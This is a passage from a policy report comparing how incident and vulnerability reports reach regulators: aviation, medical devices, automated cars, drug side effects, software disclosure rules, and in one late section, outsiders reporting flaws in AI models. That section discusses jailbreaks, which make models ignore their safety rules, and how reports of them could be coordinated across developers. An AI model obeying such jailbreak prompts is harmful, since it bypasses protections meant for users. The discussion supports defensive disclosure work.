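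Michigan's hospital reports also capture some incidents that would otherwise go unreported. Hospitals must report based on a diagnosis code and a workplace injury alone, so no nurse has to decide whether a machine was at fault. All 134 acute care hospitals complied, either by sending records or stating that they had no cases. Even so, the records included fewer than half of the amputations in the compensation claims, perhaps because some workers went to urgent care clinics or had their injuries coded as cuts at the hospital.

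The state's workplace safety regulator inspected 37 of the 426 worksites that hospital reports had identified, choosing cases where it was likely to find a hazard. It cited 30 of them for a hazard directly related to the amputation, which none had corrected by the time inspectors arrived three to six months after the injury. At one meat plant, where a worker had lost a thumb in an uncovered mixer, the inspectors also cited the company for failing to report the amputation.

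## What happened when the route was changed

When a government changes who must report, to whom or how quickly, comparing reports from before and after can show what the change did. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a new rule usually comes with new forms, promises and publicity, any of which could change how much people report. The most informative case is American aviation. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, stopped receiving a set of safety reports, and in 1979 it reduced the protection for people who filed them.

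### The warning before TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach without giving an altitude, and the captain took this to mean they could go down to 1,800 feet at once. The aircraft was still over high ground, and it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

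Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The crew reported it through an internal, anonymous reporting scheme that United had recently started for its pilots, and the airline then warned its other pilots. According to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), published in NASA's safety bulletin CALLBACK, United also notified the FAA, but no accepted method existed for spreading such a warning through the industry.

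United's representative did speak to FAA staff at the Dulles tower, and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out and usually follow the flight on radar. United also asked several of its pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, and the airline decided that it did not need to recommend any change to the FAA. TWA itself had written to the FAA in 1970 that approach clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December, then cancelled it six months later.

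A rule requiring United to tell the FAA first might therefore have changed little. Someone also had to collect such reports from every airline and recognise that a single crew's mistake pointed to a confusing procedure. At the time, pilots and controllers had no formal way to tell the FAA about unsafe procedures around airports, and witnesses at the hearing on the crash said people kept quiet for fear of punishment.

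### The FAA's own scheme and NASA's

In spring 1975 the FAA opened a reporting programme to everyone in aviation. It promised not to penalise anyone involved in an incident that was reported in time, unless it was an accident or a crime, or involved recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The Department of Transportation's *Report of the Secretary's Task Force on the FAA Safety Mission* (1975) welcomed the programme and expected it to produce full accounts of potentially serious mistakes.

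Many pilots did not trust it. One wrote to the FAA to ask whether it thought pilots were "stupid enough to cooperate". The FAA (1976) told its staff in the magazine *FAA World* that this letter was not typical, but that only about 1,500 serious reports had arrived in a year. Some of the distrust came from experience with an earlier FAA study of near collisions. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that participants in that study believed the agency had manipulated their data or left it out.

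The FAA then asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA began on 15 April 1976. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) recorded 1,464 reports in the first three months, almost as many as the FAA had counted in a year.

The promise about penalties was much the same under both recipients, so it can't explain the increase. The FAA's form had asked for a name and signature, and NASA's asked for an address and telephone number as well. Over 99% of those who wrote to NASA still identified themselves, so pilots weren't simply unwilling to give a government agency their names.

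Part of the increase may be due to support from the main pilots' and controllers' organisations rather than to NASA's involvement. The FAA persuaded these organisations to recommend the system to their members, after agreeing to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database. The FAA's figure may also leave out reports it did not consider serious, which would make the true gap smaller.

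About a third of NASA's early reports came from air traffic control staff. The FAA was both employer and regulator for most civilian controllers, and they could report to NASA instead.

### How NASA removes names and limits penalties

Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how the system works. A lawyer reads each report first. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with names attached. A specialist in flying or air traffic control reads the rest and telephones the reporter if something is unclear. The specialist then tears off the strip with the reporter's name and contact details, and NASA date-stamps it and posts it back to the reporter. Any other names of people or companies are removed from the text before it enters the database.

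An anonymous form would protect reporters just as well, but analysts couldn't call them back. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.

The returned strip also serves as the reporter's proof when seeking protection from a penalty. Reynard, who directed the system, distinguished two promises. "Use immunity" means that the FAA will not use a report against anyone. "Transactional immunity" means that it will not penalise the incident, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. Reynard thought a reporting system needed use immunity but might succeed without transactional immunity.

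In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the second promise. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. John Burton, who chaired the responsible subcommittee in Congress, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. He found fault with the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%. The president of the largest pilots' union warned that nobody would supply detailed information if the FAA could then build a case against them.

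The two sides compromised. Since July 1979, a report has protected only the person who files it, and only if the violation was inadvertent and the person has no recent violation on record. The FAA can still record the violation. It also wrote the ban on using NASA's reports into its regulations.

| | FAA receives, 1975–76 | NASA receives, 1976–79 | NASA receives, after July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
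| Whom a report protects from penalties | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Only the reporter |
| Who learns the reporter's name | The FAA | NASA | NASA |
| Reports a year, roughly | 1,500 | 5,500 | 19,000 |

The last figure is an average up to 1996, calculated from CALLBACK's total of 338,000 reports in the first 20 years, less the 16,000 that Eisenbraun gives for the first three. Reporting kept growing throughout. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the annual number of reports at 32,000, and NASA's *ASRS* gives a total of more than 558,000 by about 2002.

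The union's fear was evidently wrong, but the FAA gained less than these numbers suggest. Under the old rule one report covered a whole crew, whereas now each member needs their own, so several reports may describe one incident. Pilots also file some reports to protect themselves. Bond complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

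The FAA also gets less from each report than it would from a named witness. NASA's analysts may check an account only with the person who sent it, and the FAA cannot go back to that person. Still, the early record suggests that the FAA learned significant things from the system, although Bond said that its regional directors had not. In the system's first three months, NASA issued 130 alerts about possible hazards and received 108 replies, mostly from the FAA. In 19 cases somebody was already fixing the problem, and in another 51 the recipients had acted or said they would.

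This is the main evidence against assuming that an enforcing regulator should always receive reports first. It applies best to people reporting their own mistakes, and Reynard found that reporters admitted or described human error in more than 70% of reports. A nurse who suspects a faulty pump is in a different position, unless the nurse may also have set it wrongly. The history also doesn't show that companies would report more to a third party, because most of NASA's reports came from individuals. Distrust of a regulator can also fade. Wei and Heim note that the FAA now runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes of its own for different groups of aviation workers.

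### Near collisions that the FAA lost

Another change at the FAA left the recipient and protections the same. After most of the country's controllers went on strike in 1981 and lost their jobs, the FAA repeatedly cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that were missing from the national database.

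Pilots had been sending these reports to the regulator all along. Local offices were supposed to forward them to Washington, where staff entered them in the database only after an inspector had investigated. Some reports never reached Washington, and others were never investigated. From January 1985, local offices had to forward every report to Washington as soon as possible, staff there logged each one on arrival, and inspectors had 90 days to investigate.

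The FAA also recounted the two previous years. Its total rose from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

This comparison counts the same years twice, so a change in pilots' behaviour can't explain the difference. The old procedure had lost 40% of the 1983 reports and 49% of the 1984 reports. Pilots then reported 758 near collisions in 1985, but that further rise is much harder to interpret because the FAA was newly emphasising the subject and traffic was growing.

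A regulator-first route can therefore have its own forwarding problem. In any large agency whose local offices receive reports, the share those offices forward is the equivalent of *f* in the pump example, the share that a company passes on.

### The FDA reports that outsiders could not see

After the FDA ended its alternative summary reporting programme in 2019, manufacturers still reported to the agency, but the form of their reports changed, and so did who else could read them.

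Since 1997, the FDA had let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. Shuren says in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency granted 108 of these exemptions so that its staff could concentrate on new or poorly understood risks. The summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the public database, although from 2017 manufacturers also had to file a public "companion" report giving the number of events in each summary.

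The programme covered injuries as well as malfunctions. In the first nine months of 2018, when the FDA was already winding it down, manufacturers used it to report more than 190,000 injuries and 45,000 malfunctions, according to Kaiser Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. MedTech Dive puts the total at more than six million reports from 1997 to June 2019.

The public record on surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, was misleading, for example. For 2016, MAUDE contained 84 reports of harm involving staplers, while the FDA's internal database held almost 10,000 further malfunction reports. A hospital that searched MAUDE before buying staplers would have seen less than 1% of what manufacturers had reported.

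The FDA's advisers did not always see the full figures. In February 2019 the agency showed a panel 476 adverse events from 2017 involving a type of pelvic mesh. The panel did not hear about nearly 12,000 reports that eight mesh manufacturers had filed that year under a separate exemption for lawsuits. The FDA told Kaiser Health News that those reports had too little detail to be useful. After the news service exposed the summary programme in March, the FDA gave another panel a full count of the previously unpublished reports on breast implants.

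In 2019 the FDA also proposed stricter regulation of surgical staplers. Its review had found more than 32,000 malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*. The press coverage may have hastened the proposal, but the FDA already held the summary reports and could count them without publishing them.

Ending the programme also makes trends in MAUDE harder to interpret. The 235,000 reports from those nine months of 2018 amount to about 313,000 a year. If manufacturers had filed them individually in MAUDE, the public total would have risen by that much even with no more incidents. A newer programme still allows public summaries for more than 5,500 types of device, but only for malfunctions. Mishali and colleagues link growth in manufacturers' reports to this newer programme, but some of that growth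 may be reports that used to go elsewhere.

### A one-day deadline for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, kept the company-first route but shortened the deadline. Before 2021, car makers sent it quarterly data on claims about deaths and injuries. NHTSA learned of individual crashes involving automated driving largely from news reports, public complaints and companies that chose to call.

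In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes within one day of learning of them. The order covered both fully automated driving and driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had to update each report after ten days and send monthly reports of less serious crashes involving fully automated vehicles.

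In NHTSA's first data release, covering July 2021 to mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla, and 130 with fully automated driving. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank companies, partly because some cars send crash data to their maker automatically. Makers whose cars don't may learn of a crash only when an owner complains, and the one-day limit doesn't start until then. The order therefore collected the most driver-assistance reports from the company best able to detect crashes, and there is no equivalent count from before 2021 for comparison.

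An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day limit to five days. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and property damage below $1,000 no longer triggered a monthly report. Reported crashes could therefore fall after that date even if the cars had not become safer.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's reporting. It had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. It had sent many of the reports in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to find the cause and extent of the delays, and whether any reports were still missing.

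The late batch resembles the device manufacturers' backlogs, and Tesla's explanation raises the same difficulty. If crash data had reached Tesla's computers but no employee had looked at them, someone must decide whether Tesla "knew". That decision matters far more under a one-day limit than under a quarterly one. Fast reports can also be incomplete, as when Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports on a 2023 crash. Outsiders can check little when a company asks NHTSA to withhold the written description of each crash, as Tesla has done.

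### Side effects in patients' own words

Many drug regulators once took reports of suspected side effects only from health professionals and companies. The Netherlands and Denmark began accepting them from patients in 2003, and Britain did in 2005. European Union law has required every member state to do so since 2012. Patients no longer depend on a doctor to decide that a symptom is worth reporting.

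*Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a comparison of reports that 5,180 patients and 20,949 health professionals sent to Britain's Yellow Card Scheme between October 2005 and September 2007. Patients typically listed more suspected reactions in each report and described them in more detail. The two groups reported a similar share of serious reactions but differed in the drugs and kinds of reaction they reported.

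Patients also wrote about how bad their symptoms were and how these affected daily life, according to *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*. That review cites earlier work by Prakasam and colleagues, who found that 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported did not appear in health professionals' reports, and 5.6% to 66% were missing from medical records.

A reaction that only patients report may be a discovery or a false alarm, and these percentages don't distinguish the two. The studies also compare two groups of reporters over the same period, so they don't show how much the total grew. Some patients may have reported a reaction to the regulator that their doctor would otherwise have reported. The differences in content are more convincing, because patients had been describing such symptoms to doctors for years and the regulator was now reading their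 descriptions directly. By contrast, the Essure reports that passed through lawyers and the manufacturer often lacked even a date.

### Recipient, deadline, protection or publicity

The move from the FAA to NASA is the only case where a new recipient clearly brought in more reports, and even there the effect of the recipient is hard to separate from the effect of the protection. A pilot could believe NASA's promise to remove names because NASA had no use for them. The FAA could have made the same promise in 1975, but its inspectors would have read the names first. Relief from penalties seems to have mattered less, since it drew few reports when the FAA offered it and the number of reports kept growing after the FAA narrowed it. But some relief was always available, so nobody knows how many pilots would have reported to NASA without it.

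Publicity explains most of what changed at the FDA, and it mainly benefited hospitals, researchers and the agency's outside advisers. For patients' reports of side effects, the important change was probably who wrote them, since patients gained no new protection and had no deadline to meet.

The evidence for short deadlines is the weakest, because NHTSA changed the deadline and the list of reportable crashes together and had no earlier count for comparison. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident puts the most pressure on companies that monitor their products closely. To shorten the whole delay between an incident and its report, a regulator would also have to say how soon a company must review the data it already holds.

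## Software vulnerabilities: telling the vendor first

A software vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds one tells the software's vendor privately and publishes only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces the practice back about 30 years. The finder usually sets the deadline and enforces it by threatening to publish, whereas NHTSA sets the deadline for car makers, which starts when they learn of a crash.

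### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers on 2 March 2026 that a home router accepts commands from strangers. The researcher, known as the finder, writes to the vendor that day, explains how to reproduce the flaw and promises to keep quiet for 90 days, until 31 May. The vendor confirms the problem and releases a fix, or patch, on 15 April. The finder waits 30 days so that owners can install it, then publishes the details on 15 May. If the vendor had released no patch by 31 May, the finder would have published anyway.

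If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several companies sell routers containing the same faulty code, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The coordinator contacts every affected vendor and tries to agree with them on one publication date. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University is a well-known coordinator. It is neither a vendor nor a regulator, so reports sent there take the third-party route.

Most published flaws also get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. Nearly 300 organisations could assign these numbers, according to *Sleight of hand*, a study of China's rules published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). Each numbered flaw then goes automatically into the US government's National Vulnerability Database. American law does not generally compel anyone to submit a flaw. Unless the finder or vendor has involved a government agency, officials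 tend to learn of a flaw when everyone else does.

### Why the vendor hears first

The vendor is told first because only the vendor can write the patch, and anyone else who reads a description of an unrepaired flaw can learn how to exploit it. Anyone who reads the router report before 15 April can break into the routers, and the owners can do little about it. Every additional reader, including a regulator, adds some risk of a leak and usually doesn't speed up the repair.

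This reason is much weaker for an incident that has already happened. A report that a pump ran fast and nearly stopped a patient's heart doesn't help anyone harm another patient, so the FDA can safely read it the same day. Hospitals that hear about it can watch their own pumps more closely.

Some incident reports contain details that could help someone repeat an attack. If someone broke into a hospital's network through its pumps, a full account would describe how. But a report can give the date, the product and the harm without describing the method, so the case for secrecy applies only to the method.

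A vendor also has its own reasons to prefer secrecy, since it loses no customers over an unpublished flaw and a patch costs money. The finder's deadline is meant to stop the vendor from using the safety argument as an excuse for doing nothing. Nurses and hospitals have no comparable custom of giving a pump maker 90 days before publicizing a flaw.

### Whether publicity makes vendors faster

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured how disclosure affected patching, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. They published a later version of the paper in 2010.

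The 137% is the increase in the chance that a vendor releases a patch at any given moment, if it has not already done so. For example, a hypothetical vendor that patches 1% of its outstanding flaws each day would take an average of 100 days to patch a flaw. If publicity raised that rate to 2.37% a day, the average would fall to about 42 days.

Users don't necessarily gain from the change. In the example, they trade 100 days when few people know about the flaw for 42 days when any attacker can read about it. A private period with a deadline is meant to get some of the speed without the exposure, but it works only if vendors believe the finder will publish.

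Finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish, so the effect of publicity on patching times is hard to isolate. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted patching times using data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had made public. The raw curves did not support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible explanation is that a privately reported flaw often enters public databases only when its patch is ready. Flaws that vendors left unpatched would then be missing from the data, and patching after private reports would look faster than it was. Arora and colleagues' estimate depends on how well their statistical model accounted for such differences.

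Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, which they thought might reflect its stronger contacts with vendors or the value of its analysis. In the trial of warnings to network operators, however, direct messages worked better than those sent through national emergency response teams. The results may differ because CERT/CC dealt with the same vendors repeatedly, while the national teams had to reach thousands of unfamiliar operators.

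### Project Zero's deadline and its public list

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It gives vendors 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. At the beginning of 2020, it said vendors were fixing 97.7% of them within that time, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*.

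This figure has no comparison group. Vendors know that Project Zero publishes on time and that Google can attract attention when it does, so an unknown researcher with the same deadline might get a slower response.

Since a policy change on 29 July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of sending it. According to Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the announcement includes the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The technical details stay private. Schneier, a security writer, had "mixed feelings" about the change. One drawback is that the announcement gives attackers a hint about where to look, although a product name such as "macOS Frameworks" covers a great deal of code.

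Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* listed no open reports when the team updated it on 17 March 2026. The trial covers reports since 1 June 2025, so by the March update vendors had fixed each problem reported in the rest of 2025, decided not to fix it or shown that the software was working as intended. This is weaker evidence than the 97.7% because it doesn't show that vendors met the deadline. When the team updated the 2026 list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, on 3 November, it included at least three reports to Apple dated 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

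The list gives regulators dated proof, held by someone other than the company, that the company knows about a problem. An official who read it on 3 November would know that Apple had been aware of those flaws since 30 October at the latest. Hospitals could do the same by publishing the date and product of every report they send a manufacturer, without the patient's details.

Project Zero aimed to shorten the time before users are protected. Willis (2025), announcing the policy for the team, explained that a phone maker may have received a patch from a chip maker but not yet added it to its phones. The flaw then counts as fixed while every phone still has it. Customers can also be slow to install patches. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). Repair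 times measured at the vendor therefore understate how long people stay at risk.

### China's 48-hour rule

China brought its government into this process at the start. Since September 2021, it has required companies doing business there to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The rule covers flaws in a company's own products and, as Cary and Del Rosso read it, in products it uses. Independent researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not release code that demonstrates an attack.

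A finder who follows these rules still tells the vendor first, and the vendor must tell the ministry very soon afterward, so the ministry will usually hear of a flaw before a patch exists.

The best-known test of the rule came within three months. On 24 November 2021, a member of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported a flaw in Log4j, a free program, to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain it. Log4j records what other software does, and a vast number of business systems contained it. An attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record a particular line of text. The flaw became public about two weeks later and was named Log4Shell.

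Alibaba Cloud had followed coordinated disclosure practice, but Chinese regulators suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to them. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that the duty to report also applies to flaws a company finds in someone else's code.

If Alibaba Cloud had followed the 48-hour rule, the ministry would have known about Log4Shell by 26 November, roughly two weeks before the public. Officials could have used that time to find and protect vulnerable Chinese systems, and state hackers could have used it to break into vulnerable systems abroad. The same report could have served either purpose, so its effect would have depended a good deal on who received it after the ministry.

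### Where the Chinese reports go

According to Cary and Del Rosso, the regulation requires the industry ministry to share reports with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and conducts hacking operations inside China, and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. CNCERT/CC has its own vulnerability database, which a group of partners can access. These partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

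This shows that organisations with offensive missions can get access to the reports, but not that they used any particular report in an attack. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that the Ministry of State Security does exploit flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws in the regulation's first year and called the regulation a "likely" cause, although Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

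Two cases that did not involve reports under the 2021 regulation also suggest what Chinese agencies do with information about flaws. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future analysed publication dates in a database run by the Ministry of State Security and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Later, leaked messages from a Chinese security firm, i-Soon, mentioned a police ministry request for flaws from a hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a researcher who studied the messages called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the police ministry.

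Meanwhile the public learned less. Between 2018 and 2020, CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, but in 2022 it published ten. If the industry ministry had been passing its reports to the vendors, the same flaws should have appeared in the database once patches came out. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that at least some vendors were not receiving the reports. One foreign company that complied with the regulation told them it got no reports from the ministry about its own products, and far fewer reports from researchers in China than before.

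A rule that requires companies to forward every vulnerability report may therefore reduce the number they receive. The evidence is one company's account, and other policies may have contributed to any decline. China had already stopped its researchers from attending foreign hacking contests in 2017, and an earlier Atlantic Council study found that American sanctions had reduced reporting from some of the Chinese firms they targeted.

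Cary and Del Rosso also describe a possible benefit. If Chinese security companies can read the ministry's collection, they could learn to detect attacks on a flaw before its patch exists. American firms mostly have to wait until the flaw is public or until someone uses it against one of their own customers.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU took a narrower approach in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software or connect to other devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those that reliable evidence shows someone has used maliciously. They must also report incidents that severely affect a product's security. Most finders report flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, and these do not have to go to any government.

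| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | That there is a reportable event, and the countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | General information and a first assessment |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a patch or other protective measure is available | A full account |
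| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification | A full account |

The deadline for a final report on an exploited flaw depends on when a patch or workaround becomes available, so a manufacturer that never produces either never reaches the deadline.

All these reports go through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes first to a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, normally in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions, and ENISA gets access at the same time. The CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, says that CSIRTs may share some of the information with market surveillance authorities, which enforce the law.

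The enforcer therefore gets a filtered account from a body whose main job is responding to attacks. This separation is weaker than the one between NASA and the FAA, since CSIRTs may tell the enforcer who filed the report. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, but they can choose whom to tell based on the risk and do not have to publish anything.

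### The objections and what the law did about them

In October 2023, while the law was being negotiated, several dozen security specialists signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They warned that governments could use the reports for spying or surveillance, that a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract thieves, and that researchers might stop telling vendors about flaws if vendors had to tell governments.

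The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but addresses some of these concerns. In exceptional circumstances, a CSIRT can delay sending a report to other countries or withhold it, including at the manufacturer's request. A manufacturer can also mark its 72-hour notification so that ENISA sees only part of it until the CSIRT releases the rest. The European Commission set out the conditions in more detail in December 2025. These provisions reduce the number of readers, but the first CSIRT still gets the complete report, so they offer little protection to a manufacturer that distrusts that country's government.

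The safeguards against theft are mostly technical. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) record that an outside contractor, the national CSIRTs and the EU's own response team were all testing the website's security in June. ENISA must tell the Commission and the CSIRTs if anyone breaches it. At the same meeting, the Commission described "significant concerns" about AI models that can find and exploit flaws. Such models make a stolen report more dangerous because a thief needs less skill to turn a brief description into an attack.

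The letter's third objection is weaker under the final threshold, because a researcher who finds an unexploited flaw can still tell the vendor without triggering a government report. If an attacker later exploits the flaw, the vendor has to report it, but by then the flaw is no longer secret.

### The first months

The website opened on schedule, but ENISA published its address and a user manual only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Three days after the launch, a podcast host and his guest, a practitioner, nevertheless found the new duty "very approachable", in the words of Bressers (2026) in *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*.

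The practical problems so far are small. Companies have to type each report into a form, because the first version of the site can't take reports directly from their software. A company that picks the wrong country's CSIRT may have to submit its report again. The site also set the deadline for the 72-hour notification at 48 hours after the early warning, which is correct only if the manufacturer used the full 24 hours allowed for the warning. A manufacturer that sent its warning two hours after learning of an attack would see its next report marked overdue at hour 50. ENISA says a future release will count from the date the manufacturer became aware. The manufacturer supplies that date, as it does in the FDA's database.

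The site accepts reports only from manufacturers. ENISA tells anyone else who knows of a problem to contact a national CSIRT directly. It plans to accept voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, in a later phase but has not announced a date. Until then, a CSIRT that wants to know whether manufacturers are reporting every exploited flaw has to collect outside reports itself and compare them with the manufacturers' reports.

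Open-source developers, whose free software many companies build into their products, raise another objection. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, complained that manufacturers have no deadline for sending their fixes back to the original project. If a company had discovered Log4Shell through an attack on its own product, it could have fixed its copy and reported to a CSIRT within a day while other Log4j users waited for the fix.

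ENISA's first report on trends is due within 24 months of the start of reporting, so figures on how many reports arrive and how late they are may not appear until September 2028.

### What a government learns, and what a thief could take

| Arrangement | What a government hears about | When | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, as in the US | Flaws that finders or vendors make public | Usually at publication | Flaws that vendors repair quietly or ignore |
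| China's 2021 regulation | In principle, every flaw a company discovers | Within 48 hours | Flaws whose finders avoid telling companies in China |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | Within 24 hours | Exploitation that the manufacturer has not noticed |
| Project Zero's public list | That a named vendor has received a report | Within about a week | How the flaw works, and everything other finders report |

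How much a thief could steal depends on how many unrepaired flaws the government holds at once. Suppose vendors discover 1,000 flaws a year and take 73 days, a fifth of a year, to repair each one. A government that immediately receives every report would hold about 200 unrepaired flaws at a time. If attackers are known to exploit 2% of flaws, and vendors repair those at the same speed, a government that receives reports only of exploited flaws would hold four. Those four would also be less valuable to a thief, because attackers are already using them and defenders may be looking for signs of it.

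The government that collects all 1,000 learns much more about which vendors write poor code and which are slow to repair it. But it could learn much of this from a list like Project Zero's, or from full reports sent after the patch. Early reports are worth the risk only if officials can do something useful before the repair. Cary and Del Rosso argue that the US government couldn't, because it has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks, and vendors took an average of only nine days to produce a patch in 2018 and 2019, by one security company's count. The argument is weaker for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, because even a brief warning can let other organisations check whether they have been attacked.

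### Outsiders who find flaws in AI models

People outside AI companies also discover flaws in AI models, and several groups have proposed treating these like software vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and public databases such as the AI Incident Database. It also drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The paper extends a 2025 argument by Longpre and others for better reporting by outsiders.

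Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that the companies had reporting channels, much like the nurses in Riyadh who had never heard of the national reporting system for devices. Some of the researchers posted flaws on social media instead. The companies' forms ranged from seven to 53 questions. Of the 12 reporting systems, only three accepted anonymous reports, and four took reports only about the company's own products.

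The comparison with software works best for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A working jailbreak is a set of instructions, so publishing it before the developer can respond helps people who want to misuse the model. Outsiders often find jailbreaks, and only the developer can change the model, so the usual reasons for telling the developer first apply.

But one jailbreak may work on models from several companies, even if they share no code, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed. The finder of the Log4j flaw could report it to a single group of maintainers whose fix everyone could use, but for a shared jailbreak there may be no such group. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so finders have to contact every company themselves. FLARE-AI, the reporting form they built, lets a finder send the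 same report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a centre where a government agency could subscribe to all reports with a given label, such as cybersecurity, which would give it a parallel route for receiving them.

The comparison is weaker for repairs. A software vendor can usually find and replace the faulty code. A developer can train a model to refuse a harmful request, but a reworded version may still work, so it is hard to say when the flaw is fixed. Rules that depend on the date of a fix, such as the EU's deadline of 14 days after a patch, would be difficult to apply.

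Developers also have more influence over what counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. If the developer writes down that intent, it can exclude behaviour it does not want reported. Longpre and colleagues define flaws more broadly, to include breaches of implicit policies, which leaves more room for dispute but gives the developer less control.

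Some finders face legal risks that are rare with ordinary software. If a model produces sexual images of children, keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also recommends a safe harbour for people who test models in good faith.

Secrecy is harder to justify for many AI flaws. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in response to ordinary questions, the flaw can harm people without an attacker exploiting it. Telling only the developer leaves users unaware of the danger while the developer works on the problem.

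Outsiders can also test only the models they can reach, so these channels rarely cover a developer's own tests of an unreleased model.

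## Investigated cases: what the company knew and what the regulator was told

A regulator's database shows what a company reported but rarely what it knew at the time. Investigators can sometimes establish this from emails, test results and interviews. They have done so, at least in part, for a surgical tool that could spread cancer, breathing machines with crumbling foam, and a driverless car that dragged a pedestrian.

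### Power morcellators

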